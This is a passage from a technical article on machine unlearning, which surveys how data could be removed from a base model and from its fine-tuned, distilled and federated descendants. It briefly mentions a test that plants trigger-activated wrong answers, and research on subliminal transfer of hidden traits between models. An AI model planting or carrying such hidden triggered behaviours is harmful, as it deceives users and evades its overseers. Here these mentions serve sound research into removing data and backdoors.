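Wi is the layer for request i, and Xi contains the inputs that its forget set sends to that layer. If the layers were single numbers, 2 and 4, and their XᵀX values were 3 and 1, the fused layer would be (3 × 2 + 1 × 4)/4 = 2.5. After three requests, accuracy on new reviews was 92.4% with the fused layer and 91.0% when Chen and Yang trained one layer on each request in turn. Fusing needs the XᵀX matrices but not the text itself, which Chen and Yang count as a privacy benefit. But if X has a single row, anyone with XᵀX can recover that row, apart from its sign.

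LUNE trains ordinary low-rank adapters in a language model's attention and feed-forward layers, using contradictions of the target facts, such as "the capital of France is not Paris" or "the capital of France is Lyon". The training formula raises the probability of these contradictions, although Liu and colleagues describe it as making the unwanted responses less likely. The model therefore learns false statements, whereas a model that had never seen the fact would have no reason to deny it. This could be worse for the woman than doing nothing, because a model that keeps denying she has a particular illness suggests that she has it.

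Liu and colleagues report that, on four unlearning benchmarks including TOFU, LUNE is about as effective as full fine-tuning and methods that edit facts directly, and uses roughly a tenth of the computation. Each benchmark uses one seven-billion-parameter model, so they didn't test LUNE on a fine-tuned sibling. Chen and Yang didn't test their method on one either. The nearest evidence comes from adapters that add skills, most of which still worked when Khan, Li and colleagues moved them to a further-trained version of Mistral-7B.

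### The adapter can come off again

Separate adapters make deletions easier to track. A developer can number them, replace a faulty one and withdraw one that causes damage. Liu and colleagues consider it an advantage that the original model can be restored. For the woman, this is the main weakness, because her records never left the frozen weights. A holder who deletes the adapter file gets back the exact model that was trained on her records.

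Li and colleagues raise the same objection, calling methods that rely on external modules fragile when the weights are open. The objection applies to HiRM too, since anyone can put the original text encoder back. The forgetting can also be lost by accident, if the hobbyist downloads the hospital's main weights without noticing the adapter and leaves it out of the new merge.

Folding the adapter into the model's weights and deleting the separate file keeps the forgetting in every copy of the model, although merging the model with another may dilute it. Folding also avoids the slowdown from attached adapters. Lyu and colleagues report that 20 attached SPMs double the time per image from three seconds to six, whereas a folded model runs at its original speed.

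But folding doesn't make the forgetting more thorough. Apart from rounding, the folded model gives the same outputs as the model with the adapter attached, so any information that leaked before will still leak. Folding also doesn't make the model resistant to later fine-tuning, which partly restored concepts erased with SPM in the DreamBooth tests. Anyone who has the adapter can undo the folding by subtracting BA from the weights, and many people will have it if the developer sends it to every holder.

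SPM also has a problem because γ depends on the prompt, while a folded adapter needs one fixed strength. Li and colleagues tested SPM with γ fixed at 1, which shows how much worse SPM would perform if folded. In the table, the Hello Kitty columns give FID, so lower is better. The last two columns show how often the recognition program identified celebrities whom the edit should not have affected.

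| Method | Hello Kitty: one other character erased | Hello Kitty: three others erased | Retained celebrities: 10 others erased (%) | Retained celebrities: 50 others erased (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 89.7 | 89.7 |
| SPM, γ set by the prompt | 31.0 | 46.6 | 51.8 | 0.0 |
| SPM, γ fixed at 1 | 42.5 | 85.4 | 5.1 | 0.0 |
| SPEED | 21.7 | 26.2 | 89.1 | 88.5 |

With ten celebrities erased, holding γ fixed almost destroys the model's ability to depict the others. Lyu and colleagues had shown good sample images with 20 cartoon characters erased, but they let γ vary with the prompt. With 50 celebrities erased, SPM fails whether γ is fixed or varies. SPEED does much better, probably because it calculates all the erasures together and protects the same list of concepts throughout. A developer who trains one adapter per request and expects holders to add them up may have the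 same problem as SPM. Size eventually becomes a problem too, since 256 separate rank-8 adapters contain as many numbers as the full matrix.

It is also unclear whether such a small change could delete the woman's records even in principle. In plain gradient descent, one training step on a record changes a weight matrix by an amount whose rank is at most the number of tokens in the record. Undoing a single step on 200 tokens could therefore require a rank-200 adapter, which stores about a tenth as many numbers as the full matrix. Real training makes this harder because common optimisers rescale each weight separately and later steps build on earlier ones. Much of the effect may still lie in a few directions, so a smaller adapter could approximate it well. But even if rank one is enough to keep Snoopy out of a picture, rank 8 may not be enough to remove everything a model learned from a medical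 file.

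## What can be done for descendants that weight arithmetic cannot reach?

Adding u to a descendant makes sense only if every number in u has a matching weight in the descendant. Suppose a phone maker wants a model small enough to run on its handsets. It designs a smaller network, asks the base model millions of questions, and trains the network to give the same answers. This is distillation, with the base as the teacher and the small model as the student. The student may have learned something from the woman's records, but none of its weights corresponds to a weight in the base.

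Other descendants have the same problem. People train models on text collected from a chatbot, sometimes without knowing which model wrote it. Some holders alter the base by removing or narrowing layers, or by adding words to its vocabulary. In other cases u would fit, but nobody involved can change the weights. For example, a clinic that rents access to the hospital's model over the internet receives only its answers.

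The update u can still be partly applied to some altered copies. If a holder only added words to the vocabulary, u has no entries for the new rows in the embedding and output matrices, but it can be added to all the other weights. A holder who removed whole layers can drop those layers from u and add the rest. There seems to be no published test of either method.

An update has to be translated before it can be applied to layers of a different width. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues, 2026) shows that THESEUS, which matches activations between separately trained models, can do this too. Its alignment matrices are rectangular, so they can turn a change to a narrow layer into a change to a wide one. Transferring updates from one CLIP model to a wider one raised average accuracy on eight image tasks from 58.8% to 69.5%,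 about a third of the gain from fine-tuning the wider model directly. Padding the update with zeros to fit the wider model did not improve accuracy. When the target also had twice as many layers, accuracy rose from 73.6% to 80.2%, compared with 94.6% for fine-tuning. BiCo, the method of Son and colleagues, improved accuracy by more than 10% on a similar pair.

These experiments added skills, so they are indirect evidence about forgetting. Transfer to a distilled student is even less certain, because the update u cancels the traces that the records left in the base's weights, while any traces in the student came from the base's answers and may look quite different.

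### How a student learns from data it never saw

In the simplest route, the teacher recites part of the woman's file in an answer, and the phone maker then trains the student on that text. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) points out this risk for companies whose competitors train on their models' outputs.

Information about a training example can also reach a student through its teacher's answers about other things. In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tried to infer whether a teacher image classifier had trained on a particular photograph of a red parrot. Using only its student's predictions on ten other images, they were right 73% of the time. Only two of the ten images showed birds. The most informative ones showed other things in similar reds, which the teacher had come to classify as slightly bird-like by training on the parrot.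 The attack takes a lot of computation because the attacker typically trains 100 comparison models, some with the photograph and some without.

In distillation, the teacher often supplies soft labels, which give a probability for every possible answer rather than only the top one. A linear model with two weights shows how these labels can pass on a memorised answer even when the student is never trained on that input. Suppose that the teacher's weights are (3, −2) and that it answers "yes" when its score is positive. It has memorised that the input (1, 2) means "no", and its score there is 3 − 4 = −1. The student is trained only on (1, 0), with a score of 3, and (0, 1), with a score of −2. Those two scores determine both weights, so the student also answers "no" to (1, 2). If it had received only "yes" and "no", it might have settled on (3, −1), which gives (1, 2) a score of 1 and therefore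 the answer "yes".

Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, found the same effect in linear models with 1,600 weights. They gave the teacher random labels, so that it could only memorise them, and showed the student 80% of the examples with the teacher's scores. Once the student had about as many scores as weights, it got over 99% of the remaining examples right. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 to assign 6,000 random number sequences to 1,000 arbitrary classes. A student that saw half of the sequences with soft labels classified 52% of the others correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

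These conditions favour leakage, because teacher and student had the same design and the student trained on inputs from the teacher's own training set. Leakage also depends on how soft the labels are, which developers control with a temperature, a number that divides the scores before they become probabilities. At a low temperature, nearly all the probability goes to the top answer and the leak disappears.

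Evidence from ordinary language models is more reassuring, at least about verbatim text. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model on a million web passages and distilled it into a 1.4-billion-parameter student. They gave each model 50 tokens of a passage and checked whether it reproduced the next 50 exactly. The teacher had memorised 1,955 passages that an ordinary small model trained on the same data had not, and the student inherited only 18 of them. The student had also trained on these passages, so one that had never seen them would presumably recite even fewer. Students trained on text written by the teacher inherited 2.7 times as many of these passages as students trained on soft labels. But the test counts only exact recitation, and a model could state the woman's diagnosis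 even if it couldn't recite her file.

Tests on single records can miss the remaining influence of training data. In *Distributional Statistics Restore Training Data Auditability in One-step Distilled Diffusion Models* (2025), three membership detectors failed on distilled image generators, but their images, taken as a group, could be closer to the teacher model's training data than to comparable data the teacher had not used.

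Information may also pass between related models in another way. *Subliminal Learning*, by Cloud, Le and colleagues, describes a teacher model that prefers owls and writes only sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers comes to prefer owls too, but only if both models started from the same base. How general this effect is remains disputed, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to training with low-rank adapters. A preference for owls is also much simpler than a medical history. Still, deleting every mention of the woman from the distillation text might not be enough when the student and teacher share a base model.

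### Distilling again from a corrected teacher

The reference descendant for a student is the model produced by retraining the base without the woman's records, then training the same student on the new base's answers to the same questions. A phone maker that kept its questions can approximate this by repeating the distillation with the unlearned base instead of a retrained one. Any error in the unlearning can then carry over to the new student. The student must also start from weights that were never trained on her records, which rules out a smaller model from the same developer if it was trained on the same text.

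Training a new model from scratch takes a lot of compute. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) distils unlearned models into randomly initialised students, using the original pretraining data and as many training steps as the original pretraining. Starting from random weights discards the old ones, where suppressed knowledge might have survived.

### Partitioning the teacher in advance

*Efficient Verified Machine Unlearning for Distillation* (Quan, Li and Montana, 2025) proposes PURGE, which makes the deletion exact and the repeat need much less computation. PURGE builds on an older method called SISA. In SISA, a developer divides the training data into shards, trains a separate model on each, saving checkpoints during training, and averages the models' predictions. To delete a record, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it, starting from the checkpoint before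 the record appeared.

Ordinary distillation ruins this arrangement. If every student learns from the average of all the teachers, then one deleted record affects every student, and all of them need retraining. PURGE instead assigns each teacher to a single student. With 32 teachers and eight students, each student has four teachers of its own. It works through its questions in four chunks, and a new teacher joins in at each chunk. Suppose the woman's records were in the third teacher's shard:

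| Chunk of the student's data | Teachers whose averaged answers it uses | What happens after the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Nothing |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | Nothing |
| 3 | 1, 2 and 3 | New answers, then retraining |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | New answers, then retraining |

The developer retrains the third teacher without her records, and it answers the questions in the last two chunks again. The student then resumes training from its checkpoint at the end of chunk 2. The other seven students never learned from that teacher, so they stay as they are.

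Quan and colleagues calculate how much faster this is than retraining every student. With N students, c teachers per student and r slices per chunk (a slice is the stretch of data between two checkpoints), the speed-up is

N × (6c²r + 6c) / (4c²r + 3cr + 3c − r + 3)

The fraction is never below 1. In the example, with one slice per chunk, the fraction is 120/90, so the speed-up is about 10.7. Using 32 students with one teacher each gives a speed-up of 32. The formula assumes that shards are equal in size, that deletions are equally likely to hit any teacher, and that training time is proportional to the amount of data processed. It leaves out the time to retrain the teacher and produce new answers.

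Quan and colleagues simulated 100 successive deletions on a dataset of handwritten digits and measured a speed-up of about 32 times with 32 students. PURGE was about as accurate as having students learn from all the teachers, scoring 97.2% on the digits and 83.1% on street numbers, compared with 97.1% and 83.4%. Letting only one teacher answer each chunk worked less well, because the answers changed abruptly from chunk to chunk. With a single student and 32 teachers, this method lowered accuracy on street numbers by 7.4 points, while PURGE lowered it by 0.2.

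Partitioning itself can lower accuracy on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the combined teachers reached only 30.5% accuracy and the students about 26–27%. Quan and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the task, but each teacher had also trained on fewer than 2,000 images. Using the finished student requires running all N of its parts, and nobody has shown that a language model split this way would perform well.

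The developer has to set up this arrangement before distillation begins, so a phone maker that has already distilled an ordinary base can't divide its teacher afterwards. The developer should also keep each person's records in one shard, because deleting records spread across all 32 would mean retraining every teacher and student. The guarantee fails if the students start from pretrained weights that already contain the records, or if the developer edits the teacher instead of retraining it.

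### When students teach the teacher

Distillation can also run in both directions. *Tracing Knowledge Lineage for Federated Unlearning under Mutual Distillation* (Ding, Huang and Wang, 2026) studies a server with a large model and 50 clients with small ones. In each round, the small models train on the large model's answers to public questions, and the large model then trains on theirs. If the server deletes someone's data from the large model alone, the large model relearns it from the small models' answers.

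Whether this return fades or grows depends on the number of students. Suppose each model keeps half of its leftover knowledge from one round to the next. Each student also picks up 0.2 times the teacher's leftover, and the teacher picks up 0.1 times the leftover of each of its k students. Over many rounds, the total changes by a factor of 0.5 + √(0.02k) per round. This factor is 0.95 with 10 students, so the leftover slowly fades, but 1.13 with 20, so it grows. Ding and colleagues prove that, in their model, averaging weights can't cause such growth by itself, because it only spreads the leftover around.

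Their method, HERD, relies on the server's records. Every exchange passes through the server, so it can log which model learned from which and how many of the answers concerned the deleted data. To measure how readily knowledge passes along each kind of link, the server plants a few harmless invented facts at the start and tracks how far they spread. It adds an extra allowance for subliminal learning to links between models of the same family. It then estimates how much what remains of the deleted data in each model would contribute to all later rounds, and picks the set of models that takes the least work to correct. It corrects a student by training it on the corrected teacher's answers to the relevant questions. It also blocks later answers that concern the deleted data, and if clients were offline, it corrects them before they can pass on too much. The deleted data never leave the server.

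The simulation used a seven-billion-parameter Qwen as the large model. Half of the clients had a small Qwen and half a small Llama, and the researchers divided TOFU's invented authors among the clients. The table shows how much the models' answers about the forgotten authors overlap with the original answers, out of 100. For the last three rows, the researchers had planted a wrong answer that a trigger phrase sets off, and the score is how often the models still give it.

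| What the server deletes | Method | Large Qwen | Small Qwens | Small Llamas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One client's authors | Large model only | 29.2 | 32.0 | 29.8 |
| | HERD | 25.3 | 26.1 | 26.5 |
| | Full retraining | 24.7 | 25.9 | 26.4 |
| Ten authors from several clients | Large model only | 32.2 | 33.7 | 33.0 |
| | HERD | 26.1 | 26.3 | 26.2 |
| | Full retraining | 25.6 | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| Answers planted with a trigger | Large model only | 20.0 | 11.6 | 3.9 |
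| | HERD | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| | Full retraining | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

This is direct evidence that deleted data can survive in students with a different architecture, and that retraining on a corrected teacher's answers can remove most of it. When the server corrected only the large model, the small Qwens kept more of the deleted data than the small Llamas in all three tests. That doesn't establish subliminal learning, because the server also averaged the weights of same-family students, and the data could have spread through the averaging.

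To unlearn one client's authors, HERD corrected about 16 of the 52 places where the knowledge could be (the large model, 50 students and a store of old answers). This took 83 seconds, compared with 1,372 seconds for adding noise to every affected student and distilling it again. In the same comparison, PURGE took 449 seconds for one client's authors and 2,409 for ten scattered authors, which shows how much its speed depends on keeping related data together.

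The effects are small, though. Correcting only the large model left it 4.5 points above full retraining in the first test, and even the retrained large model scored 14.8 out of 100 on TOFU's utility measure. HERD's guarantee is also weaker than PURGE's, because it limits the expected leftover across all models, and only if the estimated transfer rates are right. HERD also needs a server that sees every exchange, but a developer who publishes a model has no record of who distilled it.

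### Correcting the output

If nobody can change the weights, somebody may still be able to change the probabilities that come out. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models*, do this with two small models. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. The two small models start out identical, and the developer trains one of them to forget. The system then adds the difference between their logits to the large model's:

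corrected logits = large model + α × (small model after unlearning − small model before)

Suppose somebody asks which genre an author writes in, and the large model has memorised "geology". With only three possible tokens and α at 1, the calculation might look like this:

| | Geology | Mythology | Horror |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model's logits | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Its probabilities | 84% | 11% | 4% |
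| Small model before unlearning | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Small model after unlearning | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Difference | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrected logits | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Corrected probabilities | 21% | 58% | 21% |

If α were 0.5, "geology" would still lead with 55%. On questions unrelated to the forgotten authors, the small models should agree, so the difference should be close to zero.

Huang and colleagues call the method δ-Unlearning. They tested it on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 that had learned all the TOFU authors, and used a pair of 7-billion-parameter models to make it forget ten of them. During training, they applied the unlearning loss to the combined output, so the small model learned a correction specific to this large model. They tuned each method until its overlap with the forgotten answers matched the retrained model's. Scores are out of 100.

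| Llama 2 13B | Forgotten authors: overlap | Forgotten authors: probability of the true answer | Retained authors: overlap | Real authors: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 95.6 | 98.3 | 96.3 | 85.2 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 38.9 | 15.2 | 95.8 | 89.5 |
| Gradient ascent on the weights | 38.8 | 3.4 | 51.2 | 52.3 |
| Gradient ascent with δ-Unlearning | 38.6 | 15.2 | 41.0 | 75.0 |
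| Trained to decline, on the weights | 38.1 | 92.5 | 85.0 | 82.5 |
| Trained to decline, with δ-Unlearning | 36.3 | 91.5 | 72.4 | 78.7 |

With gradient ascent, the offset matches the retrained model's probability exactly and protects knowledge of real authors much better than changing the weights does. But the model loses more than half of its score on the authors it should keep. Training it to decline questions does less damage, but the true answer keeps a probability above 90%, so the knowledge is still in the model.

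The clinic could use this only if its provider returned logits, and Huang and colleagues note that commercial providers have begun to restrict them. Running two 7-billion-parameter models alongside a 13-billion-parameter one also roughly doubles the computation, though the relative increase is smaller when the main model is larger. One pair of smaller models might serve several descendants with the same vocabulary, but Huang and colleagues tested it on only one large model.

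### Learned prefixes

A correction can also be added to the model's input. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, train 50 artificial tokens that the holder places before every prompt. Each token is a list of numbers that need not match any real word. For a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, this prefix has about 200,000 numbers, or 0.003% of the model's size. They train the prefix so that the model imitates a safer reference model, first by copying the reference model's answers and then by learning to prefer them to its own.

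The prefix reduced toxicity by 69%, compared with 73% for a low-rank adapter 200 times larger. It also worked on models with four-bit weights, where adding an ordinary update would often have no effect. None of these experiments involved deleting data, so they are indirect evidence that a prefix could suppress it.

A prefix can be trained with a reference model from another family, because training uses only the text that model writes. But the finished prefix is tied to the model it was trained for, because its values must match that model's width and work with its layers. Arif and colleagues did not transfer a prefix to a fine-tuned sibling. Model holders also cannot simply combine prefixes. A prefix against toxicity cut the share of prompts with a toxic response from 100% to 43%, but averaging it with one against gender bias brought the share back to 100%. Training one prefix on both problems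 in turn resulted in a share of 58%. A developer with many deletion requests would probably have to retrain the prefix for each one.

Offsets and prefixes don't change the descendant's weights, so anyone running the model can leave them off, as with a separate adapter. They suit a provider that controls all access to a model, but they can't remove knowledge from a published copy.

### Which remedy fits which descendant

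| Descendant | Remedy | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Base with extra vocabulary or missing layers | Add the parts of u that still match | None; untested |
| Model with a different width or depth | Translate u by aligning activations | None; tested only for adding skills |
| Student distilled under PURGE | Retrain the affected teacher and part of one student | Exact deletion, if the student's starting weights never contained the data |
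| Student distilled in the ordinary way, with the questions kept | Repeat the distillation from a corrected teacher | No better than the teacher's own deletion; the starting weights must also be clean |
| Models that teach one another through a server | Trace the exchanges and correct selected models | A limit on the expected leftover, if the estimated transfer rates are right |
| Model trained on collected outputs, with no records kept | Retrain without those outputs, or suppress | Deletion only if the holder can identify and remove all of them |
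| Model whose weights nobody can edit, with logits available | δ-Unlearning | None; suppression only |
| Model whose weights nobody can edit, with control over its input vectors | Learned prefix | None; untested for forgetting |
| Model available only through text | Ask whoever runs it to act | Depends on what they do |

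## What does federated unlearning show about deletion across many copies?

Suppose twenty laboratories want to train one model on their patients' scans but are not allowed to share the scans. In federated learning, a server sends the same model to each laboratory, called a client. Each client trains the model on its own scans and sends back only the change in weights. The server averages the twenty changes, usually counting clients with more data more heavily. It then adds the average to the model and sends out the result for the next round.

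If one of twenty clients withdraws and asks for its data to be deleted, the other nineteen still have a model that learned from that data. Federated unlearning tries to remove that influence, and *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (2026) defines the goal as removing it from both the shared model and every client's local model. This is the closest precedent for sending one forgetting update to many holders. It is only indirect evidence about descendants, because a client contributed the unwanted data during shared training, whereas the woman's records were in the base model before any holder downloaded it.

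### Why subtracting a client's changes isn't enough

The hobbyist who averaged three models could remove the law firm's contribution exactly because the models were averaged only once. Federated learning averages repeatedly, and a model with one weight shows why that matters. A weight of 8 fits laboratory A's data best, and a weight of 4 fits laboratory B's. The weight starts at 0. In every round, each laboratory moves its copy halfway towards the value that fits its data best, and the two copies are then averaged.

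| | Change in round 1 | Change in round 2 | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory A | +4 | +2.5 | |
| Laboratory B | +2 | +0.5 | |
| Average of both | +3 | +1.5 | 4.5 |
| B training alone | +2 | +1 | 3 |

After one round, removing A's change leaves +2, which is what B would have reached alone. After two rounds, B's changes add up to 2.5, but B alone would have reached 3. B made a smaller change in the second round because A had already pulled the weight most of the way to 4.

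The hospital's fine-tuning has the same problem, because it started from a base that had already learned from the woman's records.

### FedEraser: replaying the training

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Federated Unlearning*, introduced FedEraser, which they describe as the first method for this problem. During training, the server stores every client's update at regular intervals, for example every second round. When a client leaves, the server goes back to the initial model and rebuilds it without that client:

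1. It sends the current rebuilt model to the remaining clients.
2. Each client trains it briefly on its own data and returns the change, Û.
3. The server replaces that client's stored update U with ‖U‖ × Û/‖Û‖, which has the length of the old update and the direction of the new one.
4. It averages the corrected updates, adds the result to the model and moves on to the next stored round.

If the stored update is (3, 4), its length is 5. If the brief training gives (0.8, 0.6), the corrected update is (4, 3). In the example with one weight, the direction is only a plus or minus sign, so FedEraser would still end at 2.5.

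Storing every second round and halving the local training should make FedEraser four times faster than retraining. With 20 clients, Liu and colleagues measured speed-ups of 3.4 to 4.8 times on four small datasets, and accuracy on new data differed from the retrained model's by 0.61% on average. On CIFAR-10 photographs, FedEraser reached 56.2% accuracy, while adding up the remaining clients' stored updates gave 40.8%. A membership inference attack on the departed client's photographs scored 0.951 before unlearning (on a scale where 1 is perfect) and 0.629 afterwards, slightly below its score on the retrained model.

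Storage is a serious burden, since keeping every second round out of 200 would take about 32 TB for 20 clients and a model with eight billion weights. Later methods reduced other overheads. According to *A Survey on Federated Unlearning* (2023), FedRecover has the server estimate the remaining clients' updates from the stored history, and SIFU uses that history to find the most recent shared model on which the departing client's influence was within a set limit. SIFU's search is similar to how Model State Arithmetic looks for a clean checkpoint.

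### Subtraction and distillation

A second early method, FUKD, does make the crude subtraction. The server adds up the departing client's stored updates, each scaled by its share in the average, and subtracts the total from the final model. This damages the model, so the server repairs it by distillation, training it on the original model's outputs for unlabelled data. The server has to store the departing client's updates and find suitable data, but no client has to do any further training.

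The teacher in this repair is the model that learned from the deleted data, so its answers might restore some of what the subtraction removed. Jagielski and colleagues found the same kind of leak with their parrot photograph.

Other methods use the departing client's data instead of the stored history. *Federated Unlearning* (Halimi, Kadhe et al., 2022) has that client reverse its own training while staying within a fixed distance of a model built from the other clients' models. The remaining clients then train together for a few more rounds. *FedQUIT* (2024) also runs on the departing client's device. It trains the model to match a copy of itself in which the correct answer's score is lowered and the other scores are unchanged.

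### NoT: flipping the sign of a layer

*NoT* (Khalil, Brunswic and colleagues, 2025) requires neither stored updates nor access to the data being deleted. The server multiplies the weights of one layer, usually the first, by −1. The remaining clients then train the model together on the data they want to keep.

Flipping the first layer sends unfamiliar signals to every later layer, so the model performs badly and further training changes it a lot. But the other layers still contain most of what they learned, so recovery should be faster than training from scratch. Adding random noise to the first layer, or replacing its weights with random ones, worked little better than ordinary further training.

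The table gives their results for a small CIFAR-10 classifier with ten clients, one of which leaves.

| Method | Retained images (%) | Forgotten images (%) | New images (%) | Data sent (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 91.7 | 83.1 | 82.3 | 13.5 |
| Further training only | 92.5 | 85.6 | 82.4 | 9.4 |
| FedEraser | 88.2 | 81.7 | 80.9 | 13.4 |
| FUKD | 82.7 | 79.3 | 78.7 | 13.3 |
| NoT | 91.7 | 83.9 | 82.7 | 7.1 |

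FedEraser saved almost nothing here because the departing client had taken part from the first round, so the server had to replay everything.

This small classifier had little to forget, so a vision transformer trained on Caltech-101, a set of photographs of objects, was a harder test. After further training alone, the transformer still recognised 94.2% of the images it was meant to forget, compared with 48.3% for the retrained model. With NoT, it recognised 50.8%, using less than half the computation of retraining. NoT did worse with a ResNet-18 classifier on CIFAR-100, which still recognised 72.0% of the images it was meant to forget, compared with 60.0% after retraining.

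Negating the layer deletes nothing, since negating it again restores the old model. Any lasting forgetting must come from the training that follows, and Khalil and colleagues list the need for retained data as a limitation. The hospital could negate a layer of its own model in seconds, but it has only discharge letters to retrain it on, so it would probably end up with a model that writes letters but has lost much of its general ability.

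### Clients that keep different models

In all these methods the clients share one model, so the server can simply send them a corrected copy. Personalised federated learning is closer to the hospital's case because each client keeps something of its own. Often this is only the last layer. In a variant called Ditto, however, every client has a complete personal model, which it trains to minimise

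its own loss + (λ/2)‖θp − θs‖²

where θs is the shared model and λ sets how strongly the personal model θp is pulled towards it.

*pFedUL* (Liu, Li and Zhang, 2026) corrects the shared model once and lets each client adjust its personal part. During training, the server keeps a running average of each client's squared gradients, which indicates how sensitive each layer is to that client's data. When a client leaves, the server changes only the layers where that client's share of the squared gradients is unusually high, limits the size of each change, and broadcasts the result. The remaining clients then retrain their personal parts for one or two passes over their own data.

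The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for Ditto, with 20 clients.

| Model | Membership inference (%; 50 is guessing) | Remaining clients' accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 77.6 | 86.1 |
| Gradient ascent on every layer | 50.6 | 74.5 |
| pFedUL | 51.5 | 85.4 |
| Retraining | 50.3 | 85.8 |

In a variant where clients kept only their own last layer, they retained 97.5% of their accuracy on average, compared with 94.8% without local retraining. The whole procedure was 8.4 times faster than retraining. Gradient ascent did the most harm to clients whose data resembled the departing client's, which is another reason for the hospital to be careful.

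Two details make the results harder to interpret. The published formula moves the selected weights further from their initial values, although removing a client's influence would seem to require moving them closer. Liu and colleagues also don't specify whether the attack in the Ditto test targeted the shared model or the personal ones. If it targeted the shared model, the test didn't measure forgetting in the diverged copies.

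Ditto never adds the correction to a personal model. The client trains again with the corrected shared model in the penalty, and an example with one weight shows how far this should move it. If the client's own loss is (h/2)(w − a)², where h is its curvature and a is the value its data favours, the best personal weight is (ha + λs)/(h + λ), where s is the shared weight. Changing the shared weight by u therefore changes the personal one by

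λu/(h + λ)

Liu and colleagues set λ to 0.1. The personal weight then moves by only 9% of the correction when h = 1, but by the full correction when h = 0. Weights that the client's data determines therefore barely change, while weights that the data doesn't affect receive the full correction. Retraining would do the same in the example, because the best personal weight depends on the old shared model only through s. The hospital can't count on this result, because ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty. Two passes over the data also may not be enough to reach the best weight.

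### One correction added to every copy

In decentralised federated learning there is no server. Clients average their models with their neighbours' and then train, so each has a slightly different copy. Wu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Unlearning in Decentralized Federated Learning*, come closest to the proposal for descendants. The client that wants to delete m of its n records computes

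c = (1/(n − m)) H⁻¹ Σ ∇ℓ

where H is the curvature of its loss on the records it keeps, and the sum covers the gradients on the deleted ones. It adds random noise to c and broadcasts the result. Every client then adds 1/N of that to its own weights, where N is the number of clients. This is θp + αu with α equal to 1/N.

Suppose the model is a single number that estimates an average, and a client's records are 2, 4 and 9. If the model is at 5, the gradient on the 9 is 5 − 9 = −4 and the curvature is 1. Deleting the 9 leaves two records, so c = −4/2 = −2. Adding c to 5 gives 3, the average of 2 and 4. In a federation of ten clients, each would add −2/10 = −0.2.

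The factor 1/N is justified because repeated averaging spreads every client's influence evenly. If ten clients sit in a ring and each averages equally with its two neighbours, any unevenness shrinks by about 13% per round, so only about a thousandth remains after 50 rounds. But a model's descendants each contain the whole base, so α should start at 1, and no later averaging brings their weights back together.

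Wu and colleagues prove that the corrected models are statistically hard to distinguish from retrained ones. Before noise is added, the error is at most proportional to (m/n)², so deleting twice as many records can quadruple it. But the proof assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that every client has reached it. Under these assumptions, all the copies are identical, so the guarantee doesn't cover copies that have diverged.

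The experiments go beyond the theory, since two of the three models are neural networks. The table gives accuracy on new images when each of ten clients in a ring deletes a tenth of its data. The corrected models have had one more round of shared training.

| Dataset | Similar clients: retrained (%) | Similar clients: corrected (%) | Dissimilar clients: retrained (%) | Dissimilar clients: corrected (%) |
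|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 86.3 | 86.6 | 86.6 | 87.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 84.2 | 84.4 | 82.4 | 81.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 59.0 | 55.3 | 51.7 | 45.1 |

The correction took about 97% less time than retraining. It did well on the simpler tasks but scored 3.7 points lower on CIFAR-10, and 6.6 points lower when the clients had different kinds of data. The 6.6-point gap is uncertain because results varied by several points between runs.

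The evidence of forgetting is weaker. Membership inference was close to guessing after the correction, but Wu and colleagues give no figures from before it, so the attack may never have worked. When every client in the ring deleted all its images of the digit zero, the retrained model scored 77.7% on MNIST and the corrected one 84.0%. The retrained model presumably scored lower because it could no longer recognise zeros. The corrected model probably still could, even though this was the only model simple enough for the theory to apply.

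*Fully Decentralized Certified Unlearning* (Lamri and Maniatakos, 2025) describes another decentralised method, which avoids having several copies by passing a single model from client to client at random. The client with the deletion request takes noisy steps that make the model worse on the forget set, while the others continue ordinary training. This method needs no stored gradients and doesn't involve every client, but it only works while the model is still circulating.

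*Heterogeneous Decentralized Machine Unlearning with Seed Model Distillation* (2023) introduces HDUS, a method that works for clients whose models have different designs. Each client keeps its main model private and shares a small distilled model, which its neighbours use alongside their own main models. To delete a client's contribution, the neighbours stop using its small model. The deletion is exact and needs no retraining, but the clients must set up HDUS before they start sharing.

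### What an open-weight release lacks

A federation can record its updates, but a developer who publishes a model has no record of how holders changed it. A holder can compute its own change, Δp, by subtracting the base from its model. Even a complete record of these changes wouldn't isolate the woman's data, because no holder contributed it, so FedEraser and FUKD can't remove her records from the base.

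FedEraser's correction could still help the hospital after the developer has cleaned the base. The hospital would fine-tune the cleaned base briefly, take the direction of that change, and give it the length of the old Δp. This would take less compute than repeating the whole fine-tune, but there seems to be no published test of it. It also fails in the earlier two-weight model, where Δp was zero, because the corrected change would also be zero and the result would be the same as adding u.

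A federation also has a continuing channel to every copy. The developer of an open model can publish an update but can't find every holder or make them install it. Wu and colleagues' correction needs only one message, so publishing it might be enough for holders who watch for updates.

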